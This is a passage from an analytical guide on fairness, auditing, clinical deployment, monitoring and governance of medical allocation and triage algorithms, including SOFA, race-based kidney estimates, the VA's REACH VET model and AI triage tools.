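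A model can pass the relabelling test and still be unfair. The American software that used cost as a proxy for need would have passed, because race was not among its inputs. Some label changes also create patients who could not exist, and the model's response to them is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

### Organ failure scores in crisis triage

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives a patient 0 to 4 points for each of six organ systems, with more points for worse failure. Many American plans for a severe shortage of intensive care use it to estimate who is likely to survive, and give priority to patients with low scores.

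Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, tested three such plans on 111,885 intensive care stays by Black and white patients at 118 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. These patients had received intensive care, so the researchers could see how many survived among those the plans would have given lower priority.

Under a plan from Pennsylvania, patients scoring below 6 get the highest priority. White and Black patients qualified at similar rates, in 68.0% and 66.9% of stays. But among those who qualified, 3.8% of white patients died and 2.7% of Black patients did, a difference that an auditor comparing only the qualifying rates would have missed. In comparisons within the same hospital, Black patients' odds of death were 35% lower. The score had overestimated Black patients' risk, and two other plans gave similar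 results.

Miller and colleagues then raised the cut-off for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to make the adjusted odds of death equal among everyone who qualified. By this measure, the Pennsylvania plan would wrongly deny Black patients the highest priority in 2,601 (15.6%) of their stays during a severe shortage.

That number may be too high. The average death rate among everyone who qualifies depends partly on patients with very low scores, who would qualify under almost any rule. Fairness at the cut-off depends on the patients close to it. Among those scoring 6 to 8, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients died, a fairly small gap. A Black patient scoring 7 may well have been more likely to die than a white patient scoring 5, yet the adjusted cut-off would give them the same priority.

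The direction of the error is better supported than its size. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* also found that SOFA and two other scores overpredicted deaths, particularly for African American and Hispanic patients, although AUCs did not differ consistently by group. Miller and colleagues studied patients from before COVID-19, but in *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, Black patients with COVID-19 had higher SOFA scores without significantly higher mortality.

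### Race in kidney estimates and the return of waiting time

American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. Laboratories estimate it mainly from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore got 20.9 and could not yet start accumulating waiting time.

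The developers adjusted for race because Black participants in their studies had better kidney function on average than white participants with the same creatinine level. But this average was wrong for some patients, and the error delayed treatment as well as transplants. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race.

In mid-2022 the national transplant network barred programmes from using race-based estimates of kidney function. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes that this policy did not at first help Black patients already on the waiting list. The network addressed their situation in a second policy that December. According to List and colleagues, every kidney programme had until January 2024 to work out whether the race-neutral formula would have qualified each Black candidate earlier, apply for the missing waiting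 time and tell the candidates.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible patients at one transplant centre. The centre restored waiting time to 109 of them, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21 years. Another 104 gained no time because the centre lacked their old laboratory results. The remaining 61 had already received a transplant, left the list or died.

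This remedy went further than most because the network corrected the formula and also compensated people the old one had delayed. But it depended on old blood tests, so patients with few records from earlier care were the least likely to benefit.

### The veterans' suicide risk model

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a suicide risk model called REACH VET in 2017. Each month it ranks VA patients and flags the top 0.1% at each medical centre. Clinicians then review those patients' care and contact them to offer help.

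GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) lists all 61 inputs to the first version. They include race and gender, with extra terms for divorced men and widowed men. The Fuller Project's 2024 investigation, published in The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help*, pointed out that no group of women received a similar preference. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which raise women's risk.

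Matthew Miller, who directs suicide prevention at the VA, replied that the developers had considered sexual trauma but kept only the most powerful predictors. Divorce and bereavement, he said, predicted suicide in men but not in women. He may be right about the data, but most VA patients are men, so an input that strongly predicts women's deaths may barely improve the model's overall accuracy. Developers have to test the model on women separately to find out how much accuracy they lose by leaving such an input out.

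The list of inputs doesn't prove that the model flagged too few women. To find out whether it did, an auditor would compare the share of women's suicides that occurred among flagged patients with the same share for men. In 2022, GAO listed a VA study of the model's performance by age, sex and race as unfinished. Two years later, the VA declined to give The Fuller Project data on flagged veterans without a formal records request.

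Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, audited the model for another group, veterans with recent involvement in the criminal legal system. They recalculated scores for about 6.3 million patients in each of five months of 2018.

| Monthly average | All patients | Legal-involved patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 6,276 | 739 |
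| Suicides | 179 | 3.4 |
| Sensitivity for suicide | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Positive predictive value for suicide | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| Sensitivity for suicide or attempt | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Positive predictive value for suicide or attempt | 5.2% | 6.8% |

The model seems to identify a larger share of suicides among legal-involved veterans, but its true sensitivity for that group could be from about 3% to 43%. Even a health system with six million patients can have too few deaths in a group to estimate sensitivity precisely. Including suicide attempts gives the auditor many more cases, but it also changes what the audit measures, because the developers trained the model to predict deaths.

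McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* reports that the VA began using a revised model in June 2025. The model adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as predictors and drops race and ethnicity, according to Government Executive's *Lawmakers signal support for using AI to prevent veteran suicides* (2025). ORNL's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors, better identification of cases and "equitable performance across demographic groups". A buyer given that assurance should ask which performance measures were equal, because they can't all be equal for men and women when male veterans die by suicide at a higher rate than female veterans.

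### Whether to use race, age or disability as an input

SOFA and the old kidney formula both use creatinine, which differs on average between Black and white patients. SOFA ignores this difference, so it may exaggerate Black patients' kidney failure and lower their priority for intensive care. The kidney formula adjusted for it and delayed Black patients' transplants. An algorithm's results therefore need to be tested for unfair treatment whether or not it includes race.

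Supporters of using race argue that a model without it may be badly calibrated for some groups. List and colleagues report that race-adjusted lung tests have let some patients receive treatments that an unadjusted result might have ruled out. A single standard could also lead doctors to miss disease in some groups and overdiagnose it in others. Opponents reply that race is a social category and a poor guide to any one person's biology. Adjusting a lung test can also make damage from childhood pollution or poor nutrition appear normal. The American Thoracic Society weighed both concerns in 2023 and recommended a race-neutral formula.

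Developers can sometimes avoid choosing whether to include race in a model by measuring what race stands in for. For example, a blood test for cystatin C gives an estimate of kidney function without using race. When no such measure exists, the hospital can compare versions with and without race on the same patients and count the patients who gain or lose a place. In the United States, a hospital that keeps race in the model has duties under the Section 1557 rule.

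The case for using age as an input is stronger because age predicts death so well. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, adding age to SOFA brought the predicted death rate for Black patients closer to the observed rate, but only slightly. In the validation group, the predicted rate fell from 13.6% to 13.4%, while 12.0% of Black patients died. But List and colleagues describe a VA model that relies heavily on age to predict death within a year, and early results suggest that it underestimates the risk for Black veterans, who tend to die younger.

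Some people also object to using age on moral grounds, because they think a fair service should give every life equal weight. Others would favour the young because they have had less time to live. Better calibration can't settle this disagreement, as the dispute over age in the UK liver score showed.

Disability needs different treatment in different services. A home care formula has to count it, because disability is often the reason someone needs help. Arkansas used software that handled cerebral palsy badly. In crisis triage, supporters of considering disability can argue that some conditions reduce the chance of survival. Critics answer that a diagnosis is a poor substitute for assessing the patient, and that using it can introduce assumptions about her quality of life.

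A score can penalise disability even if none of its inputs is labelled as disability. SOFA measures brain function with the Glasgow Coma Scale, which includes a test of speech. A fully alert woman who has never been able to speak could score 11 out of 15 on that scale, which adds two SOFA points. If her other organs gave her 4 points, she would have 6 and lose the highest priority under the Pennsylvania plan. Assessors should compare her with her usual condition. An auditor can test for the problem by changing only the speech result.

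### Unequal records and missing patients

All these comparisons depend on accurate outcome records. Suppose 20 patients in group B deteriorated, but doctors moved only 15 of them to intensive care and the hospital counts only transfers. If the number of true cases in beds is still three, the measured sensitivity is 20% (3 of 15), but the real figure is 15% (3 of 20). A model trained on these records could look perfectly calibrated while underestimating group B's risk.

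Deaths are harder to miss than transfers, but officials still have to classify the cause. Local VA reports identify only about one in three suicides among patients in VA care, according to McCarthy, so the department's analysts also use death certificates. Certificates can also be wrong, and *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation* describes research on racial differences in how officials misclassify suicides.

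Inputs can also be recorded unequally. About one in three women tell the VA they experienced military sexual trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest the true figure may be more than two in three, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk (2025)*. The revised model can count the trauma only if it is in the record, so a woman who has not told her doctor may get a lower score than she should.

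Other people never enter the data. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that nearly half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had not used VA health care or benefits. A model that works only from VA health records can't flag people who have none, and an audit of its scores won't count them among the cases it missed. A hospital can look for such gaps by comparing its patients with the local population, linking its records to death registers, and asking community groups who has trouble getting care.

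## Introducing the algorithm into clinical work and monitoring it

An accurate and fair score helps only when a nurse or doctor acts on it. They can err by following an incorrect score (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance). Over-reliance gets more attention, but ignoring good advice was the more common and more serious error in controlled studies of second-opinion systems cited in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026).

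### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

A hospital can express each error as a share:

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

Suppose triage nurses receive 1,000 recommendations from a score, with these invented results:

| | Score right | Score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse follows it | 855 | 70 |
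| Nurse overrides it | 45 | 30 |

The nurses overrode 7.5% of recommendations, but that rate doesn't show whether their independence was healthy. They accepted 70% of the wrong recommendations (over-reliance) and overrode 5% of the right ones (under-reliance), and most of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even if the other 30 overrides were all correct, the nurses got 885 patients right, fewer than the 900 they would have got right by accepting every recommendation. This doesn't mean the hospital should remove the nurses, because one of the 30 mistakes they caught might have led to a death in the waiting room, while the 45 they introduced may have delayed a few people by half an hour. The hospital therefore needs to look at the harm in each cell as well as the count.

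Somebody also has to decide which recommendations were right, and often can't do so until later. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes how researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, compared the triage levels in 5.3 million emergency visits with what each patient turned out to need. Staff using the standard five-level American scale chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, usually one that was too urgent. They rated 3.3% of patients, or 176,131 people, as less urgent than they were. They initially put only about two-thirds of those who needed a life-saving intervention in the most urgent group. A new tool has to improve on that record, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

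A nurse who follows bad advice might have made the same mistake without it. To check, the hospital can ask her to enter her own level before she sees the score, for perhaps one patient in 20. If she starts with the right level and switches to the wrong one, the advice probably misled her. Researchers can also plant errors in the advice, but only with invented or past cases.

### Experiments with wrong advice

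Many people hoped that explanations would protect doctors from a bad model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

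Clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model that gave explanations than they were unaided. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, and image-based explanations did not reverse this drop.

Explanations of this kind may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was small enough that it could be due to chance.

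Bjelogrlic and colleagues point to research suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking a recommendation easier than accepting it blindly. A nurse can quickly check an explanation such as "urgent because the pulse is 140" by taking the pulse again, whereas a coloured patch on a scan gives her little to check.

Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Most products would be wrong less often, so the test was harsh, but the run of correct suggestions at the start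 is realistic. Clinicians can gain confidence in a tool that does well in its first month and keep that confidence two years later, when the tool's performance no longer justifies it.

Training in AI seems to offer less protection than one might expect. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

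| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% confidence interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the harm fell entirely on those three, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial doesn't show how often doctors go wrong in practice, because real advice is rarely wrong half the time. But a hospital that plans to control over-reliance with a training course should expect to need other measures as well.

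One possible safeguard is a warning on the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, based on ratings from three language models from different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

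That's promising, but the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light is also machine advice. If the three rating models make the same mistake as the first model, the light will be green and doctors may check less carefully than they would without it. A hospital could try a simpler version by flagging patients whom its old and new scores rank very differently.

Doctors don't always adopt a machine's suggestions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, in which physicians who had the chatbot's help wrote notes that were practically indistinguishable from those of physicians who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance, because the researchers did not test how physicians responded to planted errors.

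Novices tend to rely too much on the algorithm because they miss its errors, while experts may dismiss its good advice. Giving everyone the same training session therefore makes little sense. New nurses could practise on cases where the score was wrong, and senior nurses on cases where the score was right and an experienced colleague was wrong.

### What makes clinicians trust a tool

Bjelogrlic and colleagues held six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals to ask what people wanted from clinical AI. Between 20 and 29 people attended each, including health professionals, patients, software developers and medical students. In one exercise, 84% said it was essential to be able to request human review of an automated decision. The next priorities, at 68% each, were the factors behind an output, documentation of the training data and the model's confidence in its answer.

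The participants also compared five uses of AI, from answering patients' questions to recommending treatment, and saw triage as the riskiest. A 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and can't do barely changed their demands. They were volunteers at one hospital describing their preferences, so the workshops don't show which features would change anyone's behaviour at work.

Established theories of why people adopt technology also include social influence. A respected consultant who uses a score will probably persuade more nurses to use it than a model card would. Unfortunately, her endorsement can spread a bad tool as fast as a good one, so the hospital should at least make sure she has seen the local test results before she recommends the score.

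Staff also need to know who is responsible for the tool. The screen should show the name and phone number of a specific person nurses can call at any hour if they doubt a score. That person should be able to explain what data the developers used, look into the case and report back. If nurses raise concerns and hear nothing, they'll soon stop raising them.

Participants in Geneva rejected a proposal to record AI's involvement in prescriptions and care plans. A hospital that uses an allocation algorithm should still record the algorithm's involvement, because otherwise nobody monitoring it can tell which decisions followed the score.

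### AI-informed triage in three emergency departments

In 2025 R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues published a study of a triage tool at three American emergency departments in the Yale New Haven health system. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) used the same data to estimate the tool's financial effects. The data cover 174,648 visits from the 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool.

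The nurse enters the patient's age, sex, vital signs, complaint and medical problems, and how the patient arrived. The model estimates the risks of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and any hospital admission. If the risk of critical care or surgery is high enough, the recommendation is level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, the risk of admission determines whether it is level 3, 4 or 5. The recommendation appears within seconds with a short post hoc explanation in ordinary language, and the nurse can choose another level.

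| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Patients in level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients in levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses also got better at identifying patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, even though they rated a smaller share of patients as urgent, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). Patients in levels 4 and 5 could often go to a fast-track area, which probably explains part of the time saved. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attributed about 16 of the 19 minutes to the tool.

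Nurses who usually agreed with the tool did better than the tool alone, and nurses who often disagreed did worse than the tool alone. Taylor and colleagues point out that the first group may have had better clinical judgement to begin with, and so known when to agree. Managers who press the other nurses to accept more recommendations could turn under-reliance into over-reliance.

The study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether better triage made them healthier. The findings also call for some caution because Levin and a coauthor on the later paper are entitled to royalties from the tool and work for a subsidiary of Danaher, the corporation that sells it and funded the work. Independent researchers should repeat the study elsewhere.

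### More cases found and more false alarms

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage. Four tested models that predict critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The pooled AUC was 0.874, and in each study the model had a higher AUC than conventional triage, with differences from 0.065 to 0.120.

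The review then estimated that, in 10,000 emergency visits, such tools might lead staff to miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients and wrongly escalate care for 45 to 120 more patients. These figures were calculated from assumed cut-offs and rates of illness, not observed. They imply roughly one to ten extra false alarms for each extra case found, depending on which ends of the ranges go together. Even ten could be worthwhile if each takes five minutes, but not if each occupies the last resuscitation bay.

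The trade-off depends partly on the cut-off, which the hospital can set. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean trial of a score that predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. At each hospital, the researchers chose a cut-off that would produce about as many alerts as the existing system. If the new score then detects more cases, the hospital can respond to its alerts without more staff.

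Trials that report very large benefits need checking too. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 18,000 patients in Istanbul equally to three triage systems. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI-supported triage than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used scale. This is hard to believe, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.32 to 0.47, is so narrow that it implies several hundred deaths among the 6,000 Manchester patients, or around 6%. Normally, well under 1% of patients die in the emergency department. A buyer should wait for someone to explain or repeat this result.

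A more accurate recommendation may also change less than expected, because nurses don't classify a patient just once. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice* observed staff in three Danish emergency departments and found that they kept negotiating and revising priorities. A tool could give the right level when a patient arrives and still have little influence on whom a doctor sees an hour later.

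### What before-and-after comparisons miss

Taylor and colleagues compared each department with its own past, so anything else that changed could have contributed to the results. The first department started in May 2021, so its "before" period ran through the COVID-19 winter and its "after" period through summer and autumn. Total visits across the three departments rose by 9.6%. Levin and colleagues say shorter stays made room for the extra visits, but some patients may have been returning to hospital as the pandemic eased.

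Hospitals often buy a tool after a bad year, and a bad year tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. New software also comes with training sessions and extra attention from managers, which can by themselves improve care for a few months.

A comparison group helps with some of this. The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after − before, in wards with the tool) − (after − before, in wards without it)

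Suppose deaths fall from 2.4% to 2.0% in wards with the tool, and from 2.3% to 2.0% in the others. A before-and-after comparison of the wards with the tool shows a drop of 0.4 percentage points, but the other wards improved by 0.3 without it, so the estimated effect of the tool is only 0.1. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a similar result from an evaluation by Verma and colleagues. Mortality appeared to improve after the tool was introduced, but the controlled estimate was imprecise and compatible with no effect.

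This method assumes that both groups of wards would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption is doubtful if the hospital gave the tool to its most enthusiastic wards first.

### When a hospital can randomise the introduction

A hospital that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once can run a stepped-wedge trial, in which every unit starts without the tool and switches to it at a randomly chosen time. On most dates, researchers can then compare units that have the tool with units that don't. The Korean trial did this with four hospitals over a year, leaving a week between the old and new systems at each. It enrolled patients until March 2026, and its results should appear in 2027.

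The trial randomises only four hospitals, and its size assumes that the tool will cut cardiac arrests by 40%, so it could easily miss a smaller but worthwhile benefit. Buyers should still learn more from it than from another retrospective AUC, especially since earlier trials disagree. Kim and colleagues report that one AI display of patients' risk failed to improve outcomes, while another warning system reduced deaths, though largely in the hospitals that had developed it.

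Randomisation is easiest when a hospital has several similar wards, staff rarely move between them and the outcome is common. A rough formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome in the two groups and d is the difference between them. Detecting a fall in deaths from 2.0% to 1.8% takes about 75,000 patients in each group. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of patients who get prompt antibiotics takes about 364 in each group. Randomising whole wards instead of patients raises both numbers, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

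Smaller hospitals can therefore test whether a tool changes care, even if they can't test whether it saves lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. An AI alert raised the share who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, so the effect on survival may have been slight.

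Some allocation rules are harder to randomise. A transplant service can't use two rules to rank one national list for the same liver. It could randomly assign each liver to one of the two rules, but every patient would then wait under both, making it difficult to tell which rule had affected her survival.

### What to monitor

A tool that passed every test can get worse without anybody touching the model. Hospitals buy new equipment, change how they record things and start treating different patients. A reasonable schedule for a triage score might look like this, with invented figures:

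| What to watch | How often | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Daily | Missing blood pressures rise from 3% to 12% |
| Calibration | Monthly | The model predicts 50 cases and 70 occur |
| Results by patient group | Every three months | Sensitivity falls in one age group |
| Overrides | Monthly | One shift never overrides the score |
| Supplier updates | At every release | The new version moves many patients across the cut-off |

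Changes in the inputs usually give the earliest warning because staff can see them before outcomes are known. If a new blood pressure monitor reads five points low, the average reading drops the day it arrives, while extra deaths or missed cases could take months to show up. Staff should also watch the share of patients above the cut-off, which may jump when several inputs change slightly.

Monthly calibration figures vary by chance. If a well-calibrated model predicts 50 cases, the actual number will usually fall between 36 and 64, which is 50 plus or minus about twice its square root. A count of 70 deserves an investigation, but 60 probably doesn't unless it keeps happening. Counts for small patient groups vary more relative to their size, so it makes sense to combine several months before comparing them.

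Override rates are hard to interpret alone, as the first table in this section showed. A fall towards zero may mean that nurses have found the score reliable, that they've stopped thinking about it, or that overriding it now takes more clicks. The analysts should review a random sample of accepted recommendations alongside the overrides, because over-reliance can be found only in the recommendations that nurses accepted.

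The hospital should treat a supplier's update as a new tool. When the supplier reports which patients change places in the ranking under the new version, a hospital clinician should read the cases near the cut-off. The hospital should also restart its monitoring figures and store the version number with every score. Otherwise, an average that includes results from a better version used in May could hide a fall in sensitivity in June.

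Moving a tool to a new site requires the same care. Kim and colleagues cite a commercial AI device with European clearance that performed much worse at an independent hospital and needed retraining there before it was accurate enough.

### How good treatment makes a good model look wrong

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 ward patients a 30% risk of deteriorating. Nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of the expected cases, so 15 patients deteriorate instead of 30. The monitoring report will show that the model predicted twice as many cases as occurred. The model's positive predictive value will have halved, and its AUC will probably have fallen too, because many patients with high scores now stay well.

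If r is the risk without extra care and e is the share of cases that the extra care prevents, the hospital observes:

observed rate = r × (1 − e)

If a model predicts a rate of 30% and the observed rate is 15%, the prediction may have been correct and the nursing very effective, or the true risk may have been 15% and the nursing may have achieved nothing. The outcome figures would be the same in both cases. A supplier might respond by retraining the model on the new records. If the nursing had lowered the rate, the retrained model would underrate these patients' risk, as the pneumonia model did for patients with asthma, and stop flagging them.

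Several comparisons can help show whether the model has declined or treatment has changed the outcomes. Patients just below the cut-off get no alert, so if the model still predicts their outcomes well, a general decline is less likely. Wards that haven't started using the tool provide cleaner data, as do results from silent running. The analysts can also count rescues, such as urgent fluids or a call to the intensive care team, alongside deteriorations. If rescues rose as deteriorations fell, treatment is a plausible explanation. None of these comparisons is conclusive. To get a reliable answer, a hospital may have to hide the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients near the cut-off, with approval from an ethics committee.

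### Stop rules and a fallback

Kim and colleagues' trial had no preset criteria for discontinuing the score, on the grounds that it works passively and poses minimal risk. That seems too relaxed, because the score replaced the hospitals' conventional warning scores, which would no longer be there to flag a patient it missed.

A hospital should write its rules for stopping the algorithm before launch, when nobody's reputation or budget depends on it yet. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three emergency departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million after the tool's introduction under one way of counting costs, and by $0.9 million under another. A manager with the larger figure in mind could easily find reasons to delay stopping the tool.

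The retirement town's emergency department might adopt these rules for its triage score:

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| The software gives no level for 15 minutes, or gives a patient someone else's level | Switch it off at once |
| The version changes without the hospital's approval | Switch it off at once |
| Pulse or blood pressure is missing for more than 10% of patients in a day | Triage without the score until staff find the cause |
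| In a batch of 100 patients who needed life-saving treatment within an hour, the score put 11 or more below the two most urgent levels | Switch it off and review every miss |
| The same happens to 5 or more in a batch of 30 such patients aged 75 to 85 | Stop using the score for that age group |
| Nurses override fewer than 1% or more than 20% of levels in a month | Keep it running and review 50 cases within two weeks |

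The department can calculate how often a stopping rule will give the wrong result. If the score really catches 95% of patients who need life-saving treatment, the limit of 11 misses in 100 will wrongly stop its use in about 1% of batches. If sensitivity has dropped to 85%, the same limit will detect the problem in about 90% of batches. But a department that sees 25 such patients a month needs four months to fill a batch, so it should also review each serious miss as it happens.

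Switching off the score is safe only if staff know what to do next:

1. The nurse in charge turns off the score and tells everyone on the shift. Levels that patients already have stay on the screen, marked as unconfirmed.
2. Nurses triage new arrivals with the scale they used before, on paper if necessary.
3. Another nurse reassesses everyone still waiting, starting with the less urgent levels, where a dangerous mistake is most likely to go unnoticed.
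4. If more than 15 people are waiting, the department calls in extra help.
5. The person who answers for the tool saves the logs, informs the supplier and checks on patients the score rated while it was faulty, including those who have gone home.
6. The score returns only after someone with no stake in it has confirmed the cause and repeated the tests on recent patients.

Nurses may lose the skill that this fallback depends on. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists became worse at detecting abnormalities unaided after routine exposure to AI. The department could hide the score for one shift a month while the software keeps calculating it. Nurses would keep up their skill, and the analysts would regularly get data on patients whose care the score had not influenced.

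## Governing triage decisions

A hospital that has written its stop rules has settled who may switch a score off. It also has to settle who controls the score while it is running, which involves four decisions:

1. The aim, such as treating the sickest first or saving the most years of life. A body that answers to the public should choose it, with patients among its members, because neither medical nor statistical training shows which aim is right.
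2. The scoring rule. Clinicians and statisticians should choose the prediction target, inputs and cut-offs, and show the body that set the aim who would get the resource as a result.
3. The individual allocation. A trained person who can see the patient's details should make it, with authority to override the score and a duty to record why.
4. Any change to the rule. Whoever approved the rule should approve the change, so that a supplier can't alter who gets a bed by issuing an update.

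The first two decisions easily merge. The developers of the UK liver score made both at once when they chose its five-year limit.

Experts on a committee may also have patients who stand to gain from its decisions. The group that advises on UK heart allocation gives votes to a physician and a surgeon from each transplant centre, two lay members and one centre manager, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Cardiothoracic Advisory Group*. The doctors know the subject best, but their patients compete for the same hearts. That seems acceptable for working out a scoring rule, though two lay votes are too few for deciding what the rule should achieve.

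Overruling experts can also cause disputes. In a letter published in February by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), American patient groups complained that officials appeared to have overridden the national lung committee's unanimous recommendations, and asked how the officials had used the evidence. A board may have good reasons for rejecting expert advice, but it should publish them.

### Accountability for reasonableness

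The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed a standard for this kind of decision in the 1990s, when American health insurers were deciding which treatments to cover. They thought reasonable people would keep disagreeing about how to ration care, so they asked what process would make a limit legitimate even to those it disadvantaged. Their answer, accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions, which a hospital using a proprietary score could meet as follows.

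- Published reasons. The hospital publishes the score's aim, inputs and cut-offs, and its grounds for choosing this score over the alternatives, even if the model's parameters stay secret.

- Relevant reasons. The grounds must be ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to meeting patients' needs with limited resources. Expected survival could qualify. A supplier's bonus for denying care could not. If the model is opaque, the hospital also has to test whether irrelevant characteristics affect the ranking.

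- Revision and appeal. People can challenge a decision, and the hospital can change the rule when new evidence or arguments appear. This fails if the contract forbids the hospital to adjust a cut-off, or if only the supplier can correct a fault and it has no deadline for doing so.

- Enforcement. Someone makes sure that the hospital meets the other three conditions. It could be a regulator or a committee with the power to suspend the score, but not the supplier or the manager who bought it.

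A common objection is that a fair procedure can't settle which values should take priority. Suppose one hospital gives its last ventilator to the patient most likely to survive, and another gives it to the patient with the most years to gain. If the choice were between a 70-year-old with a 60% chance of survival and a 30-year-old with a 50% chance, the first hospital would choose the 70-year-old and the second would choose the 30-year-old. Both hospitals have relevant reasons, publish them, hear challenges and enforce their rules, so the four conditions don't favour either.

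Daniels and Sabin could reply that they turned to procedure because of this disagreement. But the procedure also depends on values, because somebody has to decide whether age is a relevant reason and who counts as fair-minded. The conditions also don't cover what a committee should do when its members still disagree after hearing every relevant reason.

The objection is sound, so a hospital should present its aim as a choice, name who made it and say how they voted. It also needs limits that no vote can remove, such as the ban on discrimination. The four conditions are still worth having because they make factual mistakes easier to find, and many failures in allocation algorithms have been factual mistakes that nobody outside could see.

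### Running a crisis triage committee

*Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for 22 hospitals in San Diego County to share intensive care if COVID-19 overwhelmed them. More than 100 clinicians, ethicists and officials in the county worked on it for three weeks in March 2020. *Allocation of intensive care resources during an infectious disease outbreak* (Fiest, Krewulak and colleagues, 2020) reviews 52 sets of triage criteria, of which 29 are step-by-step algorithms and 23 are based on points. Together the two papers suggest how a committee could work.

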